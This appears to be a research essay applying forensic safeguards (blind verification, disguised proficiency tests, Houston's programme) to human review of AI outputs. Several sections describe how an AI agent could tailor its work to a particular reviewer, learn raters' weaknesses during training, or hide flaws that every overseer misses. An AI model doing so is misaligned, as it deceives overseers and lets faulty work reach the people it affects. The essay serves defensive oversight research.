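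The laboratory also had examiners blindly recheck 174 old matches that, like Mayfield's, were each based on one print found through a database search. They confirmed all 174. This is reassuring, but a look-alike that misled both the original examiner and the second one would have counted as a confirmed match.

### How often a blind examiner catches a mistake

Experiments with known answers avoid this problem. In 2009, the FBI and the research organisation Noblis ran the first large test of fingerprint examiners' accuracy, in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. They declared a match for 0.1% of the pairs from different fingers and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs from the same finger. Other participants who judged the same pairs independently caught all the false matches and most of the false exclusions. But only five examiners made false matches, so the test provides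 little evidence about how often two people would wrongly match the same similar-looking prints from different fingers.

According to *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, a second examiner who didn't know the first one's decision would repeat 19% of false exclusions, in which an examiner wrongly concludes that two prints came from different sources. When examiners judged the same pairs again themselves, they repeated 30% of their own false exclusions. A second examiner is therefore a better check than having the first one look again, but the two aren't fully independent. If they were, the second would repeat only about 7.5% of the first one's false exclusions.

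*Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues, 2020) attributes disagreements partly to the images and partly to examiners' personal thresholds for reaching a conclusion. Everyone can be misled by the same badly smudged print, but an unusually low threshold misleads only the examiner who has it. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, about 80% of 173 examiners made no false matches or false exclusions, and a small number made most of the errors, so a randomly chosen second examiner would usually be one of the more accurate ones.

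*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) tested examiners on prints from searches of the FBI's current database, the kind of search that led to Mayfield. Each of the 156 participants was assigned 100 pairs of prints. The responses are public, as To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, so other researchers can work out how often two examiners make the same mistake.

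There is much less evidence on what happens when the second examiner knows the first verdict. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, found only one study of this in firearms work. It used real European cases, and the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first verdict. If informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, for example, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. Since nobody knew the right answers, the study can't show how many of the extra disagreements caught an error.

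Scurich and Albright consider non-blind verification worse than useless when it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. They seem right about how much weight a court should give the second opinion, even if a verifier who knows the first conclusion sometimes catches an obvious mistake.

### The chance that both overseers are wrong

Suppose two overseers each approve a faulty output with probability *p*. If their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that both approve it is *p*². If they tend to make the same mistakes, it is higher:

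P(both approve) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two overseers' mistakes. It is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when the overseers always make the same ones. The formula follows from counting a mistake as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. The covariance of the overseers' results is then P(both approve) − *p*², and the variance of each is *p*(1 − *p*). Since *r* is the covariance divided by the variance, rearranging gives the formula above.

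With *p* = 10%, a second overseer helps by very different amounts:

| Correlation *r* | Both approve the faulty output | Second approves it if the first did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

For the fingerprint examiners' false exclusions, the rates of 7.5% and 19% imply a correlation of about (0.19 − 0.075) / (1 − 0.075) ≈ 0.12. The figure is rough because the two rates come from different analyses. With a correlation that low, a blind second examiner still catches most mistakes.

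### How tailoring and shared bias change the correlation

The correlation depends on the outputs being judged as well as on the two people judging them. In the earlier example with three overseers, each of the flawed outputs A, B and C scored 9 with one overseer and 3 with the other two. Suppose the overseers approve anything that scores at least 8. If the system tailors a third of its outputs to each overseer, each would approve a third of the flawed outputs, but no two would approve the same one. The correlation would then be −0.5, and a second overseer would reject every flawed output that the first approved.

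The fourth flawed output scored 8 with all three overseers, so they would all approve it. A second opinion, or several more, would not help catch it.

Real work probably falls between these extremes. Suppose 5% of faulty outputs would fool every overseer, and each overseer independently misses about 5.3% of the rest, so each misses about 10% in total. Two overseers would both approve 5.3% of the faulty outputs, and three would all approve 5.0%. More overseers could never bring this share below 5%.

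A second overseer is therefore a good protection against a system that tailors its work to the first. But if the system needs both approvals, it has an incentive to find flaws that both overseers would miss. If it can identify them, it can also tailor its work to the pair. The agent could supply forty tests for Maya and a long explanation for a colleague who trusts long explanations, though this could fail if the extra material made either of them suspicious.

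The team can make tailoring harder by randomly choosing the second overseer after the agent has submitted its work. This also helps when the first overseer has to be a particular specialist. If a team has only one encryption expert, the agent knows she will review every change to encryption code, so a randomly chosen colleague can check each change separately. The colleague may miss technical faults but could notice that the agent has written to please the expert.

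Training can raise the correlation between two overseers' errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that optimising research for human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If mistakes that most people notice earn a low reward, a system will learn to avoid them, leaving the mistakes that most people miss. A correlation measured early in training could therefore overstate how useful a second overseer will be later.

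### Checking an answer after seeing it

Two overseers who don't know each other's verdicts can still make the same mistake, because both have read the system's answer. Recchia and colleagues studied how people check such answers. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received questions GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

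Participants were right 74% of the time without this guidance and 73% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants who spent 20 minutes checking each answer did no better than if they had accepted it.

Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be right. The research was still of some use, as people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

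The guidance may have failed because much of it was poor. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions would help a non-expert find the truth. Recchia and colleagues note that their participants lacked expertise in these subjects and that stronger methods, such as multi-round debate, might do better. They also tested a weaker form of debate with 192 people and found no overall advantage there either.

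They also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people who could talk to a model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy can produce a good average score, but two overseers who use it will both accept the model's answer to any question that neither can answer.

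A second overseer should form her own view before she sees the system's answer, if the task allows it. She can answer a factual question herself, or predict what a program should do before reading the code. This is harder when the work is a long argument with no short answer to predict.

### When ten studies share one flaw

The same problem affects a developer who combines many pieces of evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a hypothetical AI system that writes ten papers, each providing evidence that its successor isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. The papers would be strong evidence if they were independent. But if they all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong.

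Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the only source of error is an assumption that all ten share, the chance is 20%.

According to the paper, such correlation has three sources. The AI agents that write the research share training data and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), the people who review it share biases, and the work relies on the field's methods and assumptions. It is easy to spot that two papers use the same technique, but harder to spot the dependence that can exist among a group of papers even when no two of them appear related. The paper also warns that existing scalable oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine correlated, uncertain conclusions.

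It might be better for one of the ten reviewers to look for assumptions that, if false, would undermine several papers at once, instead of reviewing a single paper. Giving each paper to a different reviewer wouldn't help if all ten reviewers accept the shared assumption.

### Adding an AI rater

If people share biases, an AI used as the second judge might make different mistakes than they do. Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on a fact-checking task, where people and an AI rater judged whether statements were true. They used the AI's judgement when it was confident and human judgement when it was unsure. This combination was more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

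In one experiment, people had help from an AI assistant. Seeing its verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on it too much, while seeing only the evidence it had found led to more appropriate trust. The human and the AI rater should therefore judge separately before anyone combines their verdicts.

An AI rater isn't automatically independent of the system it judges. If both come from the same model, the rater may miss the same faults the system missed in its own work. A rater from another developer may be safer, although models trained on similar data could still make the same mistakes.

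A fixed AI rater is also easier to learn about than a person. If the same model scores millions of outputs during training, the agent can learn the rater's weaknesses from the rewards. Adding an AI rater would protect Maya from an agent that has learned only her habits, but the agent might learn the rater's habits too. The team could switch between several raters and keep at least one out of training.

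### Settling disagreements

A second opinion is useful only if the team handles disagreements well. In 2006, the Inspector General worried that a verifier who disagreed with a match might be "talked into" agreement, especially if a supervisor would otherwise declare the verifier wrong, and suggested that new examiners start again instead.

The FBI continued to let examiners discuss their disagreements. They exchanged notes and talked, and if they still disagreed, the dispute went to their managers and finally to a special board. Examiners told the Inspector General in 2011 that they felt free to disagree and that nobody had pressured them to change their minds. Until that year, though, they didn't have to record disagreements they settled between themselves. A case file could therefore show two experts in agreement, with no record that one had first reached a different conclusion. The revised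 rules required a record of every dispute and a blind check of any disputed match.

How a team settles disagreements can matter as much as having a second overseer at all. Suppose each overseer approves 10% of faulty outputs and rejects 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Faulty output approved | Sound output rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 10% | 10% |
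| Both must approve | 1% | 19% |
| A third, blind overseer settles disagreements | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| The two talk, and either is equally likely to prevail | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the second overseer adds nothing. The two overseers disagree about 18% of faulty outputs, and if the mistaken one wins half of those disagreements, this lets through 9% of faulty outputs, which cancels the benefit of the second opinion. The result would be the same if their mistakes were correlated, because they would disagree less often but would both miss more of the faulty outputs.

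Discussion should do better than a coin toss, because one overseer may point out a fault that the other can check. If Maya's colleague shows her that moved appointments still trigger the old reminder, she will probably change her mind. But in this example, discussion beats a third overseer only if the person who is right prevails more than 90% of the time. The third overseer would also be wrong more often than usual, since disputed cases tend to be hard. The team could have the third overseer judge the work blind and then read both colleagues' written reasons before making a final decision.

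Consensus can also hide an error that most people make. Scurich and Albright describe a 2023 test in which firearms examiners compared four bullets with a sample from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun, and one was obviously different. For each of the other three, about 19% of examiners wrongly declared a match and nearly half answered "inconclusive". The company that ran the test accepted "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer, even though the right answer was that the bullets didn't match.

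In a real case in Rhode Island in 2024, three examiners matched two items that came from different types of gun. In the 2023 test, only one examiner in 279 made this kind of mistake on the obviously different bullet. If errors that rare were independent, three examiners would almost never make the same one, so the three in Rhode Island had probably influenced each other or shared a misunderstanding.

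An AI developer could mistake agreement between overseers for accuracy. Two overseers who both trust fluent writing will often agree, whether or not they are right. A high rate of agreement is reassuring only with separate evidence that they are right, such as results from planted test cases.

### What a second opinion costs

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty, and each overseer wrongly approves 10% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. The first overseer approves 10 faulty outputs and 810 sound ones. If the two overseers' mistakes are independent, a second overseer who reviews all 820 catches 9 of the 10 faulty outputs, or about one for every 91 reviews, but also rejects 81 sound outputs, which someone then has to review again. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, the second overseer catches only 4.5 faulty outputs on average,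 or about one for every 182 reviews.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the fault would do. A team would carry out 91 reviews to stop a hospital from sending patients to the wrong appointment, but not to correct the colour of a button.

The FBI focused blind verification on conclusions about single prints, where it thought the risk of error was highest. A software team could likewise verify every change that might harm patients and only a random sample of the rest. Checking a random fifth of approved outputs takes a fifth of the work and catches only about a fifth of the faults, but it shows how often two overseers disagree when they judge separately, and it covers types of work that the team has wrongly assumed to be safe.

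Sampling can also discourage tailoring if the second verdict affects the system's reward. In the example with three overseers, tailoring gained the system 3 points. If a second overseer checks a random 10% of outputs and always catches the tailored ones, the penalty must exceed 30 points to make tailoring unprofitable. If she checks 20%, the share engineers rechecked in Gujarat, the penalty must exceed 15 points. In practice it would have to be somewhat higher, because she would miss some tailored outputs and penalise some honest ones by mistake.

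The team should draw the sample after the system has submitted its work, just as it should when choosing the overseers. Otherwise the system could do honest work on the outputs the second overseer will check and tailor the rest.

The sample should also include some work that the first overseer rejected. If the second overseer receives only approved outputs, she knows the first verdict before she starts. Reviewing rejected work also recovers sound outputs. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the first overseer rejects 180, of which 90 are sound, and a blind second overseer would approve 81 of those 90. She would recover about one wrongly rejected output for every two reviews, whereas reviewing approved work would turn up faults much less often.

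## Testing the protections, and where the forensic comparison fails

A team that blinds its overseers, picks them at random and checks their verdicts still needs to test them on cases with known answers to learn whether fewer mistakes get through. Forensic laboratories call these *proficiency tests*. Accredited laboratories have to use them, but examiners usually know when they are taking one.

### Why declared tests mislead

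Error rates on commercial firearms tests are usually 1% or less, and Scurich and Albright note that examiners cite their scores in court. The president of a major test supplier has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. Kelley, Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *How do latent print examiners perceive proficiency testing?*, found that fingerprint tests were not especially challenging either. Examiners said the items most like real casework were the hardest, so a high score on the easier items is weak evidence of how well someone would handle a smudged print.

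People may also work differently when they know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a national study from 1977 in which laboratories received both declared tests and samples disguised as routine work. The laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on the disguised samples.

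But a declared test can also make examiners look worse than they are. In the 2023 firearms test where none of the bullets matched the sample, some participants were "assuming an identification had to be present" because tests usually contain a match.

A *blind proficiency test* avoids both problems because the examiner thinks it is an ordinary case. Laboratories have been slow to adopt such tests, according to Gardner and Neuman's *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* (2023).

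### The Houston programme

The Houston Forensic Science Center examines evidence for the city's police but operates independently of them. It began blind testing in 2015 with blood samples from drink-driving cases. Staff from a separate quality division buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the supplier's label and put the tubes in a standard police kit. They invent a driver, using a website that generates fake names, and take the kit to the police property room.

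Other kinds of evidence need different methods. Volunteers' fingerprints are in the local database under false names, so an examiner who searches for a planted print can find a "suspect". Some of the drugs and guns are items the police were about to destroy. The division sends requests in the names of police officers who have agreed to this, then tells them about each request so that they don't give the test away if an examiner calls.

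The tests were hard to disguise as real cases. Examiners spotted some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat, so staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Other examiners recognised guns from the laboratory's own collection, or found prints on a crowbar where nobody would hold it. One examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly called it a test, although she had never handled that gun. Anyone who identifies a test gets a gift card, and anyone who guesses wrong pays a dollar.

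By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 cases and the laboratory had completed 901. Examiners knew about 40 of the completed cases, which were firearms checks, and spotted 51 of the other 861, or about 6%. The rate was 11% for drugs and one in 107 for fingerprint comparisons. The programme has continued, reaching 4,078 cases over ten years, according to the January 2026 papers for Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026).

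Hundl and colleagues report that the laboratory completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, but "satisfactory" doesn't always mean correct. A fingerprint examiner still passes if the search software fails to list the right person, and a firearms examiner can pass by answering "inconclusive" when the marks are poor. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) and *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) give more detail.

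| Evidence | Tests | False positives | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol | 317 samples, 89 without alcohol | None | – |
| Fingerprints | 376 prints | None | No match found for 41%, though the person was in the database |
| Firearms | 558 determinations with a known answer | None | 40% inconclusive when a definite answer existed |

Most of the missed fingerprint matches occurred because the search software had not listed the right person. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) reports that examiners missed only two matches when it had. A declared test in which examiners were only given two prints to compare could not have revealed these search failures.

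Finding no errors in the firearms comparisons is less reassuring than it sounds. Only 143 comparisons involved different guns, and examiners called 74% of those inconclusive. Finding no false matches in 143 independent comparisons would still be compatible with a false-match rate of about 2%, and these weren't fully independent because many came from the same case. Two examiners also had to agree on each conclusion, so the results measure the laboratory's procedure better than any one examiner's skill.

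*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that tests like Houston's can supply the error rates that courts have lacked. This will take a long time for firearms, because the laboratory aims for one test a month.

The programme's most useful discoveries so far may be the small ones. One analyst captured only some of a phone's text messages because of how they were formatted. In another case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. The laboratory changed its procedures after each case. Sometimes the test itself was flawed. In one such test, an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a cocaine sample that the quality division had contaminated.

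### Planting flaws in AI work

A software team could test its reviewers in much the same way. It would take real outputs from its AI agent, add a fault to some, and send them all through ordinary review. The team would need to include sound outputs because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Recent tests of AI reviewers offer some guidance on which faults to plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. People may also find omissions hard to catch, since nothing on the page is wrong. The forty tests the agent wrote for Maya had this kind of fault, because none covered a moved appointment. A team that planted only visible mistakes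 could easily overestimate how well she catches faults.

The team should also check that its planted faults are real. *Tampered ML* (2026) plants flaws in designs for machine-learning experiments. Human reviewers compare the original with the altered version and say which is sounder, then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it is valid.

How many faults a reviewer catches depends on how much she checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that looked for wrong figures in short financial reports. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one figure in the companies' accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. Tests should therefore plant faults in overseers' everyday work and give them their usual amount of time.

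If Maya catches eight out of ten planted faults, her true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If she catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. But if she reviews 20 changes a week and one of them is a test, the 5% share Houston aimed for in 2018, she needs about two years to reach 100 tests. Pooling all six programmers' results would be quicker but would hide their individual biases.

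The team can also measure a particular bias, such as Maya's trust in tests. It could plant similar faults and attach a long list of passing tests to some of them, chosen at random. If Maya catches 80% of the faults without a list and 50% of those with one, her trust in tests lowers her detection rate by 30 percentage points.

A program has to stop a planted fault from reaching patients if the reviewer approves it, much as Houston keeps the DNA profiles from its test cases out of the national database. The program must also keep the results from the agent, which could use a list of the faults Maya missed to exploit her.

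### A swap test for tailoring

Planted faults show how well overseers judge, but not whether a system is tailoring its outputs to one of them. A proposed *swap test* might show this. In a hypothetical example, an agent writes a batch of outputs expecting Maya to review them. Maya and her colleagues judge the batch, but the colleagues don't know her verdicts or whom the agent was writing for. Everyone also judges a batch of ordinary outputs, on similar tasks, that the agent wrote without any information about its reviewer.

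| Outputs | Approved by Maya | Approved by her colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Written for Maya | 70% | 40% |
| Ordinary | 50% | 50% |

The ordinary outputs show that Maya is no more lenient than the others, so her leniency can't explain why she approves more of the work written for her. The estimate of tailoring is the gap in the first row minus the gap in the second:

(70 − 40) − (50 − 50) = 30 points

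If Maya had approved 80% of the ordinary outputs, the estimate would be zero. The sample has to be fairly large. With 50 independent verdicts for each percentage, the margin of error on the 30-point estimate is about 27 points, and with 200 it is about 14.

A gap could also come from ordinary helpfulness, if the agent explained its work in terms that Maya follows and her colleagues don't. The team can check this with tasks that have known answers. If the extra approvals are for sound work, the agent may just have explained it well to her, but if they are for faulty work, it is probably exploiting a bias.

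The team has to run the test separately for each overseer, since an average could hide one exploitable person among many, as it did with the therapy chatbot. As with second opinions, the team should choose which outputs to swap only after the agent has submitted them. A swap test can't detect a flaw that fools the whole team, because Maya and her colleagues would approve outputs with that flaw equally often.

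### Are overseers like forensic examiners?

The argument for borrowing forensic safeguards assumes that examiners and overseers are both experts who judge under uncertainty, that the safeguards reduced error in forensic work, and that they would also work on AI outputs.

Forensic examiners are a fairly good comparison for someone like Maya, who reviews code for a living, but a weaker one for many other overseers. The 11 firearms examiners in Houston had 5.5 to 23 years' experience of one narrow task. A rater may judge a legal answer and then a medical one, and scalable oversight exists because the human judge often knows less than the system.

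Examiners can also decline to decide, and in Houston they often did. A rater who has to pick the better of two answers must guess when she can't tell which is better. Developers could let her answer "can't tell", but they shouldn't reward the system for answers she can't judge, or it might learn to write obscurely.

### Did the safeguards reduce error in forensic work?

Researchers have mostly measured bias rather than the effects of blinding, so it is still an assumption that blinding has made real casework more accurate.

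The best evidence for random assignment comes from Gujarat's pollution audits, where it was introduced together with better pay and repeat measurements. Nobody has shown that it produces a similar gain in a forensic laboratory.

Independent verification has more direct support. In the FBI's fingerprint research, a second examiner who didn't know the first examiner's verdict avoided about four fifths of the first examiner's false exclusions. But Gardner, Kelley and Pan found in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing* that the verification procedures participants used on declared tests did little to reduce errors.

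In Houston's firearms section, 8 of 40 cases led to a consultation over different conclusions when second examiners couldn't see the first examiner's notes. In the section's disguised test cases, where the second examiner could normally see the notes, Neuman and colleagues found only one such disagreement on record between 2018 and mid-2021. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases differed, but hiding the first verdict probably leads to more disagreement. Nobody reported which of the eight disagreements exposed a mistake, so these figures don't show whether it also reduces errors.

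Blind tests could settle much of this. A laboratory could randomly assign disguised cases to examiners working with or without a safeguard, then compare their errors. Houston's published results include no such comparison. Hundl and colleagues cite an estimate that blind testing itself can cut error rates by as much as 46%, depending on the examiner's bias and the penalties for mistakes, but they can't confirm it with their own data.

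### Evidence that adapts to its judge

A safeguard that works on fingerprints might still fail on AI outputs because, unlike a fingerprint, an AI output can be tailored to the person examining it. This most weakens context blinding, because a system can put its persuasion into the work itself instead of the argument, which overseers see last.

It also weakens tests that use planted faults. A colleague who adds a fault to code hasn't designed that fault to get past Maya, so she may catch most planted faults and still miss the ones the agent hides from her.

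The best reply is to hide the overseers from the system and draw one only after the work is fixed, so that the work, like a fingerprint, is not tailored to the person who examines it. The team can also make its tests harder. Houston deliberately used some guns that mark bullets poorly, and it created about half of its firearms cases with two different guns of the same class. A software team could go further and have a separate AI system use Maya's record to write faulty changes aimed at her. This would measure her worst performance, which matters more here than her average. Neither reply helps with faults that every overseer would miss.

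### A contest that training repeats

An AI system in training may produce millions of outputs and learn from the score of each, whereas a burglar leaves a few prints and learns nothing from the examiner's verdict. Suppose one output in 10,000 happens to contain a flaw that most overseers reward. Someone who reviewed 1,000 outputs would probably never see the flaw, but it would appear about 1,000 times in a training run with 10 million scored outputs, often enough for the system to learn from it.

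This undermines anonymity and random assignment, because the system can learn what pleases the pool of overseers without knowing anything about individual members. It also makes a second overseer less useful as training goes on, because the remaining faults are increasingly ones both overseers would miss.

Developers can keep some overseers out of training and have them judge samples of the system's later work. If these overseers approve much less of it than the reward model predicts, the system may have learned the weaknesses of the raters behind that model. But a developer who retrains the system whenever these overseers object, and keeps the first version they accept, is in effect resubmitting until someone approves. Some of the overseers should therefore judge only the final version, though even they would share the biases that most people have.

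### Work without a known answer

Real forensic cases have no answer key either, so Houston's laboratory makes test evidence with known answers. It still had to exclude 12 bullet comparisons from its results because the invisible ink that identified the gun had rubbed off or staff had never applied it. The section's manager compared the bullets again and couldn't tell which gun had fired them either.

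Creating a known error is much harder in research on whether an AI model is safe. A team can plant a wrong calculation, but it may not know how to imitate the mistake it fears most, such as a false assumption that the whole field accepts. Tests with planted errors are then weak evidence of whether overseers would catch the errors that matter, and agreement between independent overseers can't show this either.

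Sometimes it becomes clear later whether an overseer was right to approve an AI's work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies keep a record of the defects in AI-generated work, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review, before the work went into use, or afterwards. If the company also recorded who had approved each piece of work, it could see which overseers and which safeguards had let defects through. But the record would leave out defects that nobody discovers, and would come too late for decisions that can't be reversed, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

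### Far more work than people can review

The Houston Forensic Science Center handles over 30,000 requests a year, while a reward model may score millions of outputs. This difference in volume weakens independent verification most, because verification doubles the human work. The volume also makes a human case manager impractical for all but a small share of outputs.

The number of outputs a system produces matters less for measuring the error rate than for catching the errors. By planting 1,000 faults that represent the work as a whole, an evaluator could estimate the share that overseers catch to within about 3 percentage points, whether the system produces 30,000 outputs or 30 million. Houston's staff spent roughly 5,000 hours making evidence for their 4,078 cases, or a little over an hour each. At that pace, making 1,000 planted faults would take about 1,200 hours, and AI could do much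 of the work.

Even if people review 1% of 10 million outputs without making a mistake, they can't catch faults in the other 9.9 million. The developer therefore has to ration human review as it would second opinions, putting the riskiest outputs first and sampling the rest.

One advantage of the larger volume is faster testing. Houston needed five and a half years to collect results from 51 disguised firearms cases. A developer with a few hundred raters could collect enough verdicts for a swap test in a day.
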